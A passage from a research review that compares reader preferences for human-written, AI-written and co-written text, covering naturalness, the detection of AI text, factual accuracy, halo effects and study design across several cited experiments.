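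A stronger test would give survey answers real consequences. Researchers could tell half of the respondents that they would receive a month of articles from whichever source they chose, and ask the other half the usual hypothetical question. If both groups chose human writers equally often, the lack of consequences would not explain the survey result. To test whether people care about writers' incomes, the researchers could sell stories and give the money to the writers.

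Social desirability needs a different test, because Abel and Johnson's participants made their decisions privately. Researchers could use a list experiment, in which half of the respondents see four unrelated statements and the other half see the same four plus "I would rather read a very good story by AI than an average one by a person." Respondents would say only how many statements they agreed with, so nobody would have to reveal their view of AI. If the two groups agreed with an average of 1.9 and 2.4 statements, about 50 percent must agree with the extra one. If only 35 percent agreed when asked directly, many people were probably hiding their view.

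Without such a test, we can't say how much of the stated preference for human writing is an attempt to look good. Social pressure can also affect real purchases. Abel and Johnson point out that someone might pay more for a human-written book because other people will see them supporting a writer. Measuring private choices would miss this motive.

### Which preference counts

The case for stated preference is that people can care about things they can't detect in a text. Someone who buys free-range eggs because of how the hens live may not taste the difference, and choosing battery eggs in a blind tasting wouldn't prove that they don't care about the hens. Similarly, in Abel and Johnson's experiment, 81 percent of the people who valued human writing more said it was more meaningful. A blind comparison hides who wrote the text, which is what matters to them.

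In surveys, people can also say what they want from the whole supply of writing, which they can't express in a single choice between two texts. A reader might choose the AI story in every pair and still not want a bookshop with only AI stories, because they would miss the variety or because writers would lose their jobs.

The advantage of measured preferences is that they reflect texts people have read. A survey respondent may be imagining a chatbot's writing from years ago, and may change their mind after seeing a better example. Ellis and Huang also found that people struggle to describe their preferences even when they have a financial reason to do it well. The choices of similar readers are better evidence than opinions about AI for predicting which of two unlabelled articles readers will enjoy more.

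There is no single measured preference, since the result can depend on the labels and on whether people see the texts together. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that finding reversals between separate and joint evaluation doesn't settle whether either is reliable. People who see only one option may overlook something important that is hard to judge alone. A comparison can reveal it, but may also draw attention to a difference people would never notice in ordinary use.

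Neither stated nor measured preferences show what people really prefer in every situation. For clearly labelled articles, the most relevant evidence is how people choose when they know the source, have read the text and must give something up for it. For unlabelled articles, blind choices can show how much readers will enjoy the wording, but not whether they would agree to go without the label, because participants weren't told the source.

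## Naturalness and its part in preference

When readers say that a text sounds natural, they may mean that it is fluent, idiomatic or human. A fluent text reads smoothly, so nobody has to go back over a sentence. An idiomatic one uses the words a native speaker would choose in that situation. A text seems human if readers believe that a person wrote it. Good writing often has all three qualities, but they can come apart, as in these invented versions of a note to an upstairs neighbour:

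| Note | Fluent | Idiomatic | Seems human |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Water through the ceiling again last night, third time now, sorry to go on, can you get your plumber round today, in till 4" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Last night the water visited our ceiling again. I ask you to call your plumber today. I shall be found at home until four." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Water came through our ceiling again last night. I completely understand that these things happen, and I would really appreciate it if you could call your plumber today." | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

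The hurried note runs everything together, but any native speaker might send it. The note about the visiting water is clear and grammatical, but the neighbour would probably guess that its writer learned English as an adult. The polite note has no language errors, but its patient tone might make the neighbour suspect that a chatbot wrote it. If a researcher asked which note was most natural, readers' answers would depend on what they took "natural" to mean.

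### Recognising AI text in nine languages

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tested whether specialists could tell human writing from AI writing. They collected 16 datasets of human writing in nine languages, including news, student essays, tweets and peer reviews, and had models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write counterparts. The 19 annotators all worked or studied in natural language processing and knew AI text well. In most of the tests, they saw a human text and an AI text and picked the human one. They averaged 87.6 percent correct over almost 9,000 examples.

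Without feedback, the Czech readers in Milička and colleagues' experiment correctly told AI-written from human-written text only 55.4 percent of the time. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' results, because Wang and colleagues deliberately chose experts to find out how good people can get. Their experts' accuracy also varied greatly with the kind of text: it was 100 percent for Russian news but 50.7 percent for Vietnamese Wikipedia articles, which is no better than guessing. Models are trained on a great deal of Wikipedia text and imitate it well.

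The annotators noticed that human texts contained more names, dates and figures, referred more to local culture and religion, and varied more in length and mood. But they also relied on formatting. GPT-4o put the titles of its Italian news stories between double asterisks, and in one Arabic collection the main clue was that the human articles came as a single block of text. These clues reflect how the text was stored or laid out, so the 87.6 percent overstates how unnatural the AI's prose was.

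The researchers then asked the annotators to write new prompts that would make the models write more like people. The annotators typically asked for specific details, less formulaic structure and no special formatting. In one prompt for Arabic news, they also asked for uneven spacing. When the same annotators repeated the test on 13 datasets, their accuracy fell to 72.5 percent on average.

The new prompts also introduced new signs of AI writing. Russian summaries kept citing researchers called Smith and Jones, and Arabic tweets ended in irrelevant hashtags. Some of the added details were false. The annotators often needed to read dozens of texts before they spotted such patterns, so someone reading a single article would be much less likely to notice them.

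### Recognition and preference

Ten of the annotators also chose their favourite texts in six datasets. They could pick the human text, the AI text from the original prompt, the AI text from the more human-like prompt, or none of them. They chose the human text in about half of the cases, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among the three texts.

The annotators mostly preferred human text when they could recognise it. They could tell human from AI text almost perfectly in Chinese forum answers and student essays, and generally preferred the human versions. For Russian news, the annotator who recognised every human article preferred the human articles, while two less accurate annotators preferred the AI ones. Human and AI text were harder to tell apart in Arabic tweets and in Arabic and Russian summaries, and annotators chose the AI text there at least two-thirds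 of the time.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people prefer human writing when they recognise it and lean towards AI writing when they are unsure. The evidence for the second claim is weak, because two of the three texts came from AI and random choices would also have given AI two-thirds of the total. The results are stronger evidence that the preference for human text disappears when people are unsure than that they then prefer AI text.

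Recognition may not cause the preference, either, because the vague claims and missing details that make AI text recognisable can also make it dull. Annotators found the human essays more coherent and sincere, and complained that the AI essays sounded like lectures and used grand phrases with little meaning. They might have disliked those essays whoever they thought had written them. They had also spent a long time looking for the faults of AI text before they chose their favourites. Swapping the labels would have helped to show whether recognition caused the preference.

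One set of texts was an exception to the general pattern. The researchers selected 100 emotional questions, on subjects such as divorce and depression, from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Three of the four annotators who judged this set preferred the AI's answers, although the researchers had expected people to give the more comforting ones. Some of the Zhihu users had written sarcastic or insulting answers, and being easy to recognise as human did not make these answers more appealing.

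### Forum answers that look like AI and win

*Too Good to Be Real?* gives more direct evidence that people can prefer text that seems less human. Answers that a model wrote directly looked less human than real forum answers in 93.3 percent of comparisons but won 60.4 percent of the preference judgments. A majority vote of the 100 annotators decided each comparison.

The researchers also tested two ways of making the AI answers more human. In one, the model saw a real answer as an example. In the other, a program removed over-explained passages from the AI's draft and had a model rewrite them. The published percentages imply these counts:

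| How AI wrote the answer | AI preferred when it looked more human | AI preferred when it looked less human |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 7 of 9 pairs | 74 of 125 pairs (59%) |
| With a real answer as an example | 29 of 34 pairs (85%) | 56 of 100 pairs (56%) |
| With over-explained passages rewritten | 36 of 41 pairs (88%) | 53 of 91 pairs (58%) |

AI answers won more than half the time even when they looked less human than the competing answers, but they won far more often when they did look human. The study's headline figures don't show this connection.

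Annotators may have liked an answer because it seemed human, or decided that it seemed human because they liked it. The shared screen, which the researchers acknowledge as a weakness, makes it harder to tell which. Their attempts to make the answers more human provide only weak evidence that seeming human causes people to prefer an answer. Rewriting the over-explained passages raised the share of answers that looked more human than the real one from 6.7 to 31.1 percent, but the share that annotators preferred rose only from 60.4 to 67.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

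Votes on real answers show different preferences. The researchers collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and compared each answer's votes only with those of other answers to the same question. A language model scored a sample of 3,600 answers for explicit reasoning, emotional appeal and expression (how striking and memorable the writing was). Answers with more votes tended to score higher for expression and slightly higher for emotion, but slightly lower for reasoning. These correlations were weak, at about 0.2 for expression and around 0.1 or less for the other two.

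When asked to write more popular answers, models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation, which is the opposite of what earns votes on these sites. Annotators still preferred the models' answers to real ones.

These findings can be reconciled. Nobody posted the AI answers, so we don't know how many votes they would have received. The sample included equal numbers of human answers from four levels of popularity, so many of the answers compared with the AI's had probably received few votes. People could like a thorough AI answer more than an average forum post but less than the joke at the top of the page. Votes also depend on when an answer appears, who wrote it and how many people see it, and the researchers do not treat them as a direct measure of preference. Annotators read both answers because that is their task, while forum users can stop reading a careful explanation after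 one line.

### Natural wording in translated novels

Readers of translated fiction favoured the human version. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"*, 15 avid readers compared published English translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with translations by a system built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each novel had two readers, who read about 8,000 words of it in both versions. At least a day later, they compared the versions again in passages of about 300 words. They preferred the human translation in 19 of the 30 comparisons of whole excerpts, a result that could be due to chance. They also preferred it in 522 of the 772 comparisons of shorter passages (68 percent), which was statistically significant.

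Readers explained each choice, and the researchers sorted the explanations by theme. Natural wording appeared in 80 of the 522 explanations for choosing a human passage (15 percent), close behind smoothness with 92 and clear word choice with 87. It was the most common theme in explanations for choosing an AI passage, appearing in 35 of 250 (14 percent). Readers therefore valued natural wording about equally in human and AI passages, but found it more often in the human translations.

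In these comments, "natural" mostly meant idiomatic. In the AI version of Wiesław Myśliwski's *Needle's Eye*, a man's "legs refuse obedience". The human translator, Bill Johnson, wrote of legs that "won't do what they're told to". One reader understood both but found Johnson's version much easier and more natural. Like the water that visited the ceiling, the AI's phrase is grammatical, but English speakers don't talk that way.

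The AI's weak wording was concentrated in particular passages. Readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42 percent of the AI passages, compared with 12 percent of the human ones. But for one novel, *Hooked*, readers chose the AI version 88 percent of the time. The human lead was clearer in short passages, perhaps because readers absorbed in a long excerpt forgive an awkward page.

These readers could not reliably tell which translation came from AI. After reading both versions, they guessed correctly in 17 of 30 comparisons. Yet in 28 of the 30, they believed the version they preferred was the human one. They stated their preference before making this final guess, so many of them may have concluded that a translation was human because they thought it was better.

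The forum annotators, by contrast, often preferred an answer that they thought looked less human. The kind of text may explain this difference. Readers can recognise an AI answer on a forum by its complete explanations and orderly reasons, and still like it. Two translations follow the same author's story sentence by sentence, so readers have little to judge by except the quality of the writing.

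AI may write less idiomatically in languages other than English. In a small extra test, five readers compared human and AI translations of two novels into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese. They chose the human version in 103 of 111 passages, and four of the five correctly identified the AI version. In Polish, the AI called an obituary a "posthumous press article". The size of the gap is very uncertain with so few readers and books, but in this test unidiomatic wording made the AI translations worse and revealed that they were by AI.

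### Getting writers more involved

Models wrote all the AI texts discussed so far without a human co-writer. *CoWriter* tested whether a text reads more naturally when a person contributes more to it. Fourteen graduate students each wrote two blog posts of 750 to 1,000 words, based on research papers about everyday subjects such as smartphones and family life. For one post they used an ordinary chatbot beside a shared document. For the other they used CoWriter, which led them through planning, drafting and revision and repeatedly prompted them for their ideas and experiences. Both systems ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and let the person and the model each draft and edit, so both produced co-written text.

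The students responded directly to 235 of CoWriter's questions and suggestions, compared with 109 of the ordinary chatbot's. Five raters then compared 30 pairs of posts, and more often favoured the CoWriter posts for naturalness, storytelling and use of personal experience. The question about naturalness mentioned unnatural rhythm and excessive emphasis, so it was mainly about fluency. Eleven of the 14 students would have been more comfortable publishing the CoWriter post under their own name, and only one preferred the post written with the ordinary chatbot.

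Extra time can't explain these results, because the CoWriter sessions were slightly shorter, averaging 62 minutes against 68. But besides changing how much the students took part, CoWriter had a separate AI reviewer that criticised the draft, which might have improved the prose by itself. Three of the five raters had also been writers in the study. They did not judge their own posts, but they knew what each system's output was like. The trial had no posts by people working alone, so it cannot show how natural either kind of co-written text was compared with purely human text.

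### When seeming human helps

Seeming human probably helps a text most when it depends on the writer having lived through something or meant what they wrote. The annotators who liked the Chinese students' essays praised their sincerity, and the CoWriter posts gained from their authors' own stories. Readers may care less if they suspect that nobody had the experience, as with the personal stories that drew less empathy under a ChatGPT label.

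Naturalness matters less when readers mainly want an explanation or some kindness. On the forums, readers usually preferred AI answers even though they looked AI-written, and the people who preferred AI's replies to emotional questions were comparing them with harsh human ones. Rambling, spite and careless punctuation can convince readers that a person wrote something, but they are faults and don't make people want to read it.

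Readers' experience with writing also affects their preferences. In the fiction experiment, prose that a detector flagged as AI-written put off MFA readers but not general readers, so an editor may dislike a stylistic habit that most of a magazine's subscribers don't notice.

Making AI text more human-like therefore has no single effect on preference. In the multilingual study, Russian readers particularly liked summaries from the prompts for more human-like text, but Arabic readers favoured those from the original prompts. The prompts changed many things at once. A true, concrete example can make an article more human-like and more useful, while uneven spacing only hides that AI wrote it.

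Researchers could find out which changes matter by altering one quality at a time, such as by adding a personal anecdote or replacing unidiomatic phrases. They could ask one group which version it prefers and another which version a person wrote, so that neither question influences answers to the other. Until then, the translation study is the most practical guide for editing an AI draft. Its readers objected to awkward phrases even when they didn't know who had written them, so correcting those phrases should help whether or not the result passes for human.

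## Factual accuracy and its balance with naturalness

Researchers measure a text's true accuracy by having someone check its claims against reliable sources, and its perceived accuracy by asking readers how accurate they think it is. Most comparisons of human-written, AI-written and co-written text measure only perceived accuracy, so the text that readers rate as more accurate may contain more errors.

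Suppose one article says a bridge "opened in the early 1930s" and another says it "opened on 14 May 1934 at a cost of £3.2 million". If the bridge opened in 1932, only the vague article is right. A reader who knows nothing about the bridge may still trust the precise one more, because its writer seems to have looked the facts up.

To measure actual accuracy, researchers can split a text into separate claims and give them to fact-checkers who don't know who wrote it. They also have to decide how to count omissions and unsupported claims, and how much more a wrong drug dose should count than a wrong date.

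### Judging claims without checking them

Readers can notice an awkward phrase as they read, but they usually have to look elsewhere to find out whether a date is right. Few people do that for every claim, so they rely on signs that tend to go with careful work, such as a calm tone, exact figures, references and a clear structure. This is reasonable with human writers, because someone who takes the trouble to find exact figures has probably checked other things too. A language model can easily produce the same signs even when the facts are wrong, so they are weaker evidence of accuracy in AI text.

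Presentation also matters to people judging technical work. In *DSArena* (2026), people voted on data-analysis reports written by AI systems, and language models judged 500 of the same comparisons. People gave more weight than the models to visual clarity and presentation, and less to statistical justification. They also favoured reports with more figures and pages more strongly than the models did, but the influence of word count differed little between the two groups.

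A well-made argument can also change what people find believable. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that a language model's arguments for and against possible answers to questions changed how plausible people found those answers. People's confidence is not much of a safeguard against bad arguments. In the fallacy experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a fallacy affected people's ratings of an argument much more than their confidence in those ratings.

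### Answers with planted errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested how much errors count against an answer. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, varying the length, the language mistakes and the factual errors, and corrected the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. One answer with major errors, on coping with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing.

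Crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk compared the answers in pairs, and 20 people with at least a master's degree judged a sample of 200 pairs. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry ratings on a scale from chess where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. These are some of the ratings:

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
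| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct facts, grammatical mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

On this scale, crowd workers would choose the long answer with major errors over the short correct one about 58 percent of the time, while the experts would choose the short correct one about 69 percent of the time. Crowd workers also rated major factual errors about the same as bad grammar, while the experts minded the factual errors far more.

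The crowd workers may have been careless rather than swayed by good style. They gave all twelve kinds of answer similar ratings, and the claim about ten cups of coffee was easy to doubt without looking it up. The experts' ratings are less precise, because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. Because GPT-4 wrote every answer, the experiment shows how readers treat errors but not whether they prefer human or AI text.

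Later evidence suggests that readers choose accurate answers more often when they have the relevant facts, but still sometimes prefer the less accurate one. In a small test in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight people compared answers from AI assistants alongside the background information needed to judge them. They called 39 of the 96 pairs equally good. In the other 57, they chose the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times (72 percent). A language model gave the scores, so its mistakes may explain some of the other 16 choices. The higher-scoring answers may also have been clearer, so 72 percent may overstate how much people cared about correctness.

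### Fact-checks of COVID-19 claims

Readers preferred AI-written fact-checks of COVID-19 rumours, partly because they seemed more objective. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) collected 1,498 articles in which professional fact-checkers rejected false claims from early 2020, then had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write articles about the same claims.

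Ninety-nine American adults each compared five pairs of articles without knowing that AI was involved, giving 495 responses to each question. They favoured the AI article about 62 percent of the time on each of three questions, choosing it 308 times for clear language, 307 times for including the necessary information and 306 times for persuasiveness. Many of the other responses expressed no preference. Excluding these, the AI article won on persuasiveness 68 percent of the time.

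The researchers matched the articles for length, so the human articles averaged 351 words and the AI ones 334. But the full set of human articles averaged 765 words, so readers saw only unusually short examples of the fact-checkers' work. The models also had the advantage of learning from text written after the first months of the pandemic, when the fact-checkers were writing.

Readers explained their choices by saying that the AI articles were direct, factual and calm in tone. They found some human articles opinionated, "angry" or "accusatory". They also thought the AI articles looked professional because they mentioned several organisations and reputable sources, while some human articles relied on social media posts.

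None of this makes the AI articles more accurate. An angry fact-check can still be correct, and a social media post may be the best evidence of what somebody posted. Zhou and colleagues' automated measures found less evidence in the AI articles than in the human ones, and they warn that wrong or nonexistent references can still make an article look professional. They had the models judge the claims but did not check the facts in the articles. At best, the models classified about 94 percent of the false claims as false, but a model can give bad reasons for a correct verdict.

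AI fact-checks have also done well outside the laboratory. On the social network X, volunteers write short notes with sources, called Community Notes, for misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X publishes those that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI system that wrote 1,614 notes and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

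X labelled the AI notes as AI-written, but raters still found them more helpful. The difference was about 10 percentage points among politically moderate raters and smaller among those nearer the political extremes. To ensure that the same people judged both kinds of note, Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes still scored higher, at 0.21 against 0.18 on the platform's scale. Raters more often credited them with neutral language and good sources, much as the COVID-19 readers had.

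These raters had chosen to spend their time on fact-checking and could follow the links. Their opinions still reflect perceived accuracy, but they are better evidence of actual accuracy than the opinions of paid participants skimming an article.

### Hybrid answers about climate change

In the climate benchmark *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025), "hybrid" answers, which combined human and AI work, won most often, but they also had more chances to win because each question had several hybrids and only one answer of each other kind. The best answer to a question was a hybrid 70.3 percent of the time, an answer by AI alone 19.1 percent, and a merged answer 10.5 percent.

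For each hybrid answer, the model Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed an outline and a person edited it. The model then turned the edited outline into a draft, which the person also edited. Forty climate researchers, mostly PhD students and postdocs, prepared 92 percent of these answers. Seventeen Advocates, who run public workshops on climate change, prepared the rest. Gemini wrote the AI answer alone, using web searches, and made the merged answer by combining all the others. The researchers and Advocates then judged the answers in pairs, leaving out their own. PageRank, a ranking method that gives more credit for beating strong answers, identified the best answer to each question.

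Each question had at least three hybrid answers. With exactly three, a random choice of the best answer would be a hybrid 60 percent of the time. The published totals suggest there were usually more. The judges compared about 3,990 different pairs among 1,330 answers, which implies about seven answers per question if they covered every pair. Five of the seven would be hybrids, so a random choice would be a hybrid 71 percent of the time, almost exactly the published figure. It would be the AI answer about 14 percent of the time, so the AI answer's 19.1 percent is slightly better than chance.

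The ratings from the pairwise choices correct for the number of answers:

| Answer | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Hybrid edited by an Advocate | 1044 |
| AI alone | 1033 |
| Merged by AI | 1011 |
| Hybrid edited by a climate researcher | 1007 |

By these ratings, the AI answer would beat a climate researcher's hybrid about 54 percent of the time. The Advocates' hybrids scored highest, though not clearly above the AI answers. The Advocates made more edits and searched for more evidence than the researchers did, so an editor's effort may matter as much as their expertise.

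The benchmark has no purely human answers because it was meant to test AI models. Huebscher and colleagues needed many good answers and had little expert time, so everyone worked in an editing program where a model supplied the first draft. The results therefore can't show whether hybrid answers are better than human ones.

The expert judges also did not always prefer the answer they thought most knowledgeable. In a later round, they compared the best hybrid answer to each question with answers by four stronger models. The hybrids tied for second overall, although they ranked last for knowledge and first by a wide margin for images. OpenAI's o3 ranked first for knowledge but fourth overall. When a group of senior climate scientists re-judged 72 of the disputed comparisons, they gave images less weight and agreed more with an automated judge, which ranked the hybrids lower.

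Even experts can vote for an answer that contains a factual error. On a question about how a particular set of climate simulations worked, the most popular answer named the wrong atmospheric model, according to Gemini 2.5 Pro's analysis of the votes.

References were the clearest case of text looking more accurate than it was. The models invented 10 to 25 percent of their references, depending on the model, and 50 to 80 percent of their image links when the instructions required an image. They had no web search in this round, so current systems that search should do better. But a working link shows only that the page exists, so someone still has to read the page to see whether it supports the claim.

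### Preference and learning

Another way to find out whether readers choose well is to test what they learn. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*, had people answer six questions about a scientific study before and after reading an article about it. Raw gain is the second score minus the first. The researchers also used a normalised gain, which divides the raw gain by the room left for improvement:

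g = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

Someone who goes from 40 to 85 percent has a raw gain of 45 points and a normalised gain of 0.45/0.60 = 0.75.

Soós and colleagues compared news articles by two AI systems built on the same small model. They had trained one of them on articles that scored well with simulated readers. People preferred its articles in 87 percent of comparisons, but learned only slightly more from them:

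| Measure | Ordinary system | Trained system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after reading | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| Raw gain | 44.6 points | 45.7 points |
| Normalised gain | 0.719 | 0.777 |

Final scores differed by about a sixth of a question out of six. The difference in normalised gain was only just statistically significant, and the difference in raw gain was not significant.

An article that is only slightly better can win 87 percent of the time if nearly everyone notices the improvement. The readers here did favour the articles that taught people slightly more. However, they could compare the articles with the paper's abstract, which news readers would rarely have, and accuracy was the reason they gave most often for their choices.

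The study also compared human-written news with other human-written texts. After reading articles from the website ScienceAlert, students answered 80 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 75 percent after reading the papers' abstracts and 49 percent after reading posts on X. The news articles took almost twice as long to read as the abstracts. The study did not compare the news articles with AI-written ones, so it can't show which readers would prefer or learn more from.

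Older studies suggest that clear AI text can help readers understand. In *From Complexity to Clarity* (2024), people understood research better from simple GPT summaries than from the more complex texts published by a scientific journal. In *Translating Legalese* (2023), people who read GPT-4's summaries of court cases were more likely to identify the decision correctly than people who read summaries by human experts, and they found the AI summaries clearer. But readers can also understand false statements, so tests of learning reflect accuracy only if the questions come from a reliable source. Soós and colleagues based their questions on the papers' abstracts.

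### Separate votes for each quality

A single vote for the better text doesn't show how readers balanced accuracy against wording. Researchers can ask about each quality separately, as Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues (2025) did for Primeape, a dataset they describe in *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab*. Fifteen native English speakers compared 1,242 pairs of AI responses and answered five questions about each pair, including these three:

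- Naturalness: "Which response is more human-like?"
- Truthfulness: "Which response is more truthful?"
- Overall quality: "Which response is best overall?"

The other questions covered relevance and safety. For each question, the annotators could choose either response, "both are good" or "both are bad". The last two options are more informative than a single "tie" option, which would not distinguish two truthful answers from two false ones. However, the truthfulness votes measure perceived accuracy, and "human-like" is only one meaning of naturalness. To study the kinds of text compared in this report, researchers would also have to ask readers of human-written and co-written text the same questions.

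Asking about each quality separately can reveal differences that a single vote would hide. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers preferred AI simplifications to the original summaries for ease of understanding in 73 of 92 judgments and for simplicity in 70. For naturalness, 36 judgments favoured the AI version, 14 favoured the original and 42 were ties. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of patient records, doctors thought that the AI summaries left out less of the important information but included far more that was unnecessary, and they saw few inaccuracies in either kind.

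However, readers may not answer separate questions independently. A reader who likes a text may rate everything about it more highly, which psychologists call a halo effect. Wu and Aji's accuracy votes show signs of this. Experts gave the long correct answers an accuracy rating of 1180 and the short correct ones 1040, although neither contained errors. On the Elo scale, that gap means they would call the longer answer more accurate about 69 percent of the time. A halo effect may also explain the almost identical totals for clarity, information and persuasiveness in the COVID-19 study.

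The rating form can strengthen the halo effect. In the climate study, judges had to name at least one respect in which their preferred answer was better, so someone who simply liked an answer still had to credit it with a specific strength. Having different people answer each question would avoid this. Fact-checkers would then work from a plain list of claims without seeing the prose.

### Pairs in which accuracy and naturalness conflict

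When the more natural text in a pair is also the more accurate one, a reader's choice can't show which quality mattered. Suppose this is true of 400 pairs out of 500. A reader who always picks the more natural text and ignores the facts would still choose the more accurate one 80 percent of the time. The other 100 pairs, in which one text is more natural and the other more accurate, can show which quality matters more to the reader.

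Imagine that fact-checkers and a separate group of naturalness judges have identified these 100 pairs, and that one new reader chooses the better text in each:

| Error in the more natural text | Pairs | Natural text chosen | Accurate text chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Serious | 40 | 19 | 21 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 36 |

Readers chose the natural text 64 percent of the time (margin of error about 9 points). They chose it in 75 percent of the pairs with minor errors but only 48 percent of the pairs with serious errors. The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of errors, and researchers should report how large the differences in accuracy and naturalness were.

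Now suppose that the researchers skipped the fact-checking and asked the same readers which text was more truthful. The 36 readers who chose the accurate text all say it is more truthful. Of the 64 who chose the natural text, 44 also call it more truthful because they like it. Those 44 pairs no longer look like conflicts, since the same text appears to be both more natural and more truthful. Readers chose the accurate text in 36 of the remaining 56 apparent conflicts, so the halo effect raises the share choosing accuracy from 36 to 64 percent, even though no reader's choice changed.

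Real datasets may contain few pairs with a clear winner on accuracy. Two programs that predicted the Primeape votes were right 75 and 81 percent of the time about truthfulness, but only 30 and 44 percent about naturalness, possibly because most of the truthfulness votes were the same, for instance "both are good".

Researchers can also create conflicts between accuracy and naturalness by planting errors, as Wu and Aji did, or by making correct sentences clumsier. This keeps length and subject constant, whereas two naturally occurring texts may differ in many other ways. The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as a plausible wrong date, because readers' reactions to absurd advice are weak evidence of how they react to mistakes they could easily miss.

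### Whether co-written text combines the strengths of both

Readers might prefer co-written text because one writer supplies accurate content and the other natural wording. Some readers of the research abstracts described the AI-edited versions as combining the two, although readers who didn't know the source showed no clear preference for them. The person or the AI could supply either quality. For example, a scientist might provide the findings and have AI make them readable, or a translator might correct unidiomatic phrases in an AI draft.

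Co-writing with AI can also reduce accuracy. When AI simplified scientific summaries, it sometimes replaced technical terms with general phrases that were easier to read but less precise, so experts edited the summaries to restore the meaning. The researchers evaluated the edited versions with automatic measures instead of readers' votes. *FactPICO* (2024), an older comparison of medical summaries by three models, found a clear trade-off between simplicity and factual accuracy.

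Very few studies cover both naturalness and actual accuracy for all three kinds of text. The closest large comparison is *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026), which measured only helpfulness. In February 2026, X introduced notes that its AI model Grok drafts and then revises using corrections and context suggested by volunteers.

The suggestions improved the notes, with final versions scoring higher for helpfulness than first drafts. Revisions that responded to a challenge to the main claim helped more than other revisions. But only 1.8 percent of these collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 percent of AI-written notes and 9.0 percent of human-written ones.

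The low success rate of collaborative notes is not directly comparable with the rates for AI and human notes. X needs at least five ratings to score a note, and the median collaborative note had only five raters, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human ones. More than three-quarters of the posts with a collaborative note had no other kind of note, so those posts may have been harder to check or less interesting to volunteers. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had predicted that human and AI writers together would do better than either alone. The low success rate doesn't disprove this, because collaborative notes can still help by covering posts that would otherwise have none.

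To test properly whether co-written text wins by combining the strengths of both writers, researchers could give the same information and task to a person, a model, and a person and model working together. They could then measure accuracy, naturalness and overall preference with separate groups. If the explanation is right, co-written text should beat AI-written text mainly where fact-checkers found errors in the AI's version, and beat human-written text mainly where readers found the human wording less natural. If it wins just as often in comparisons without those problems, something else must explain the result, perhaps the extra time two writers spent on it.
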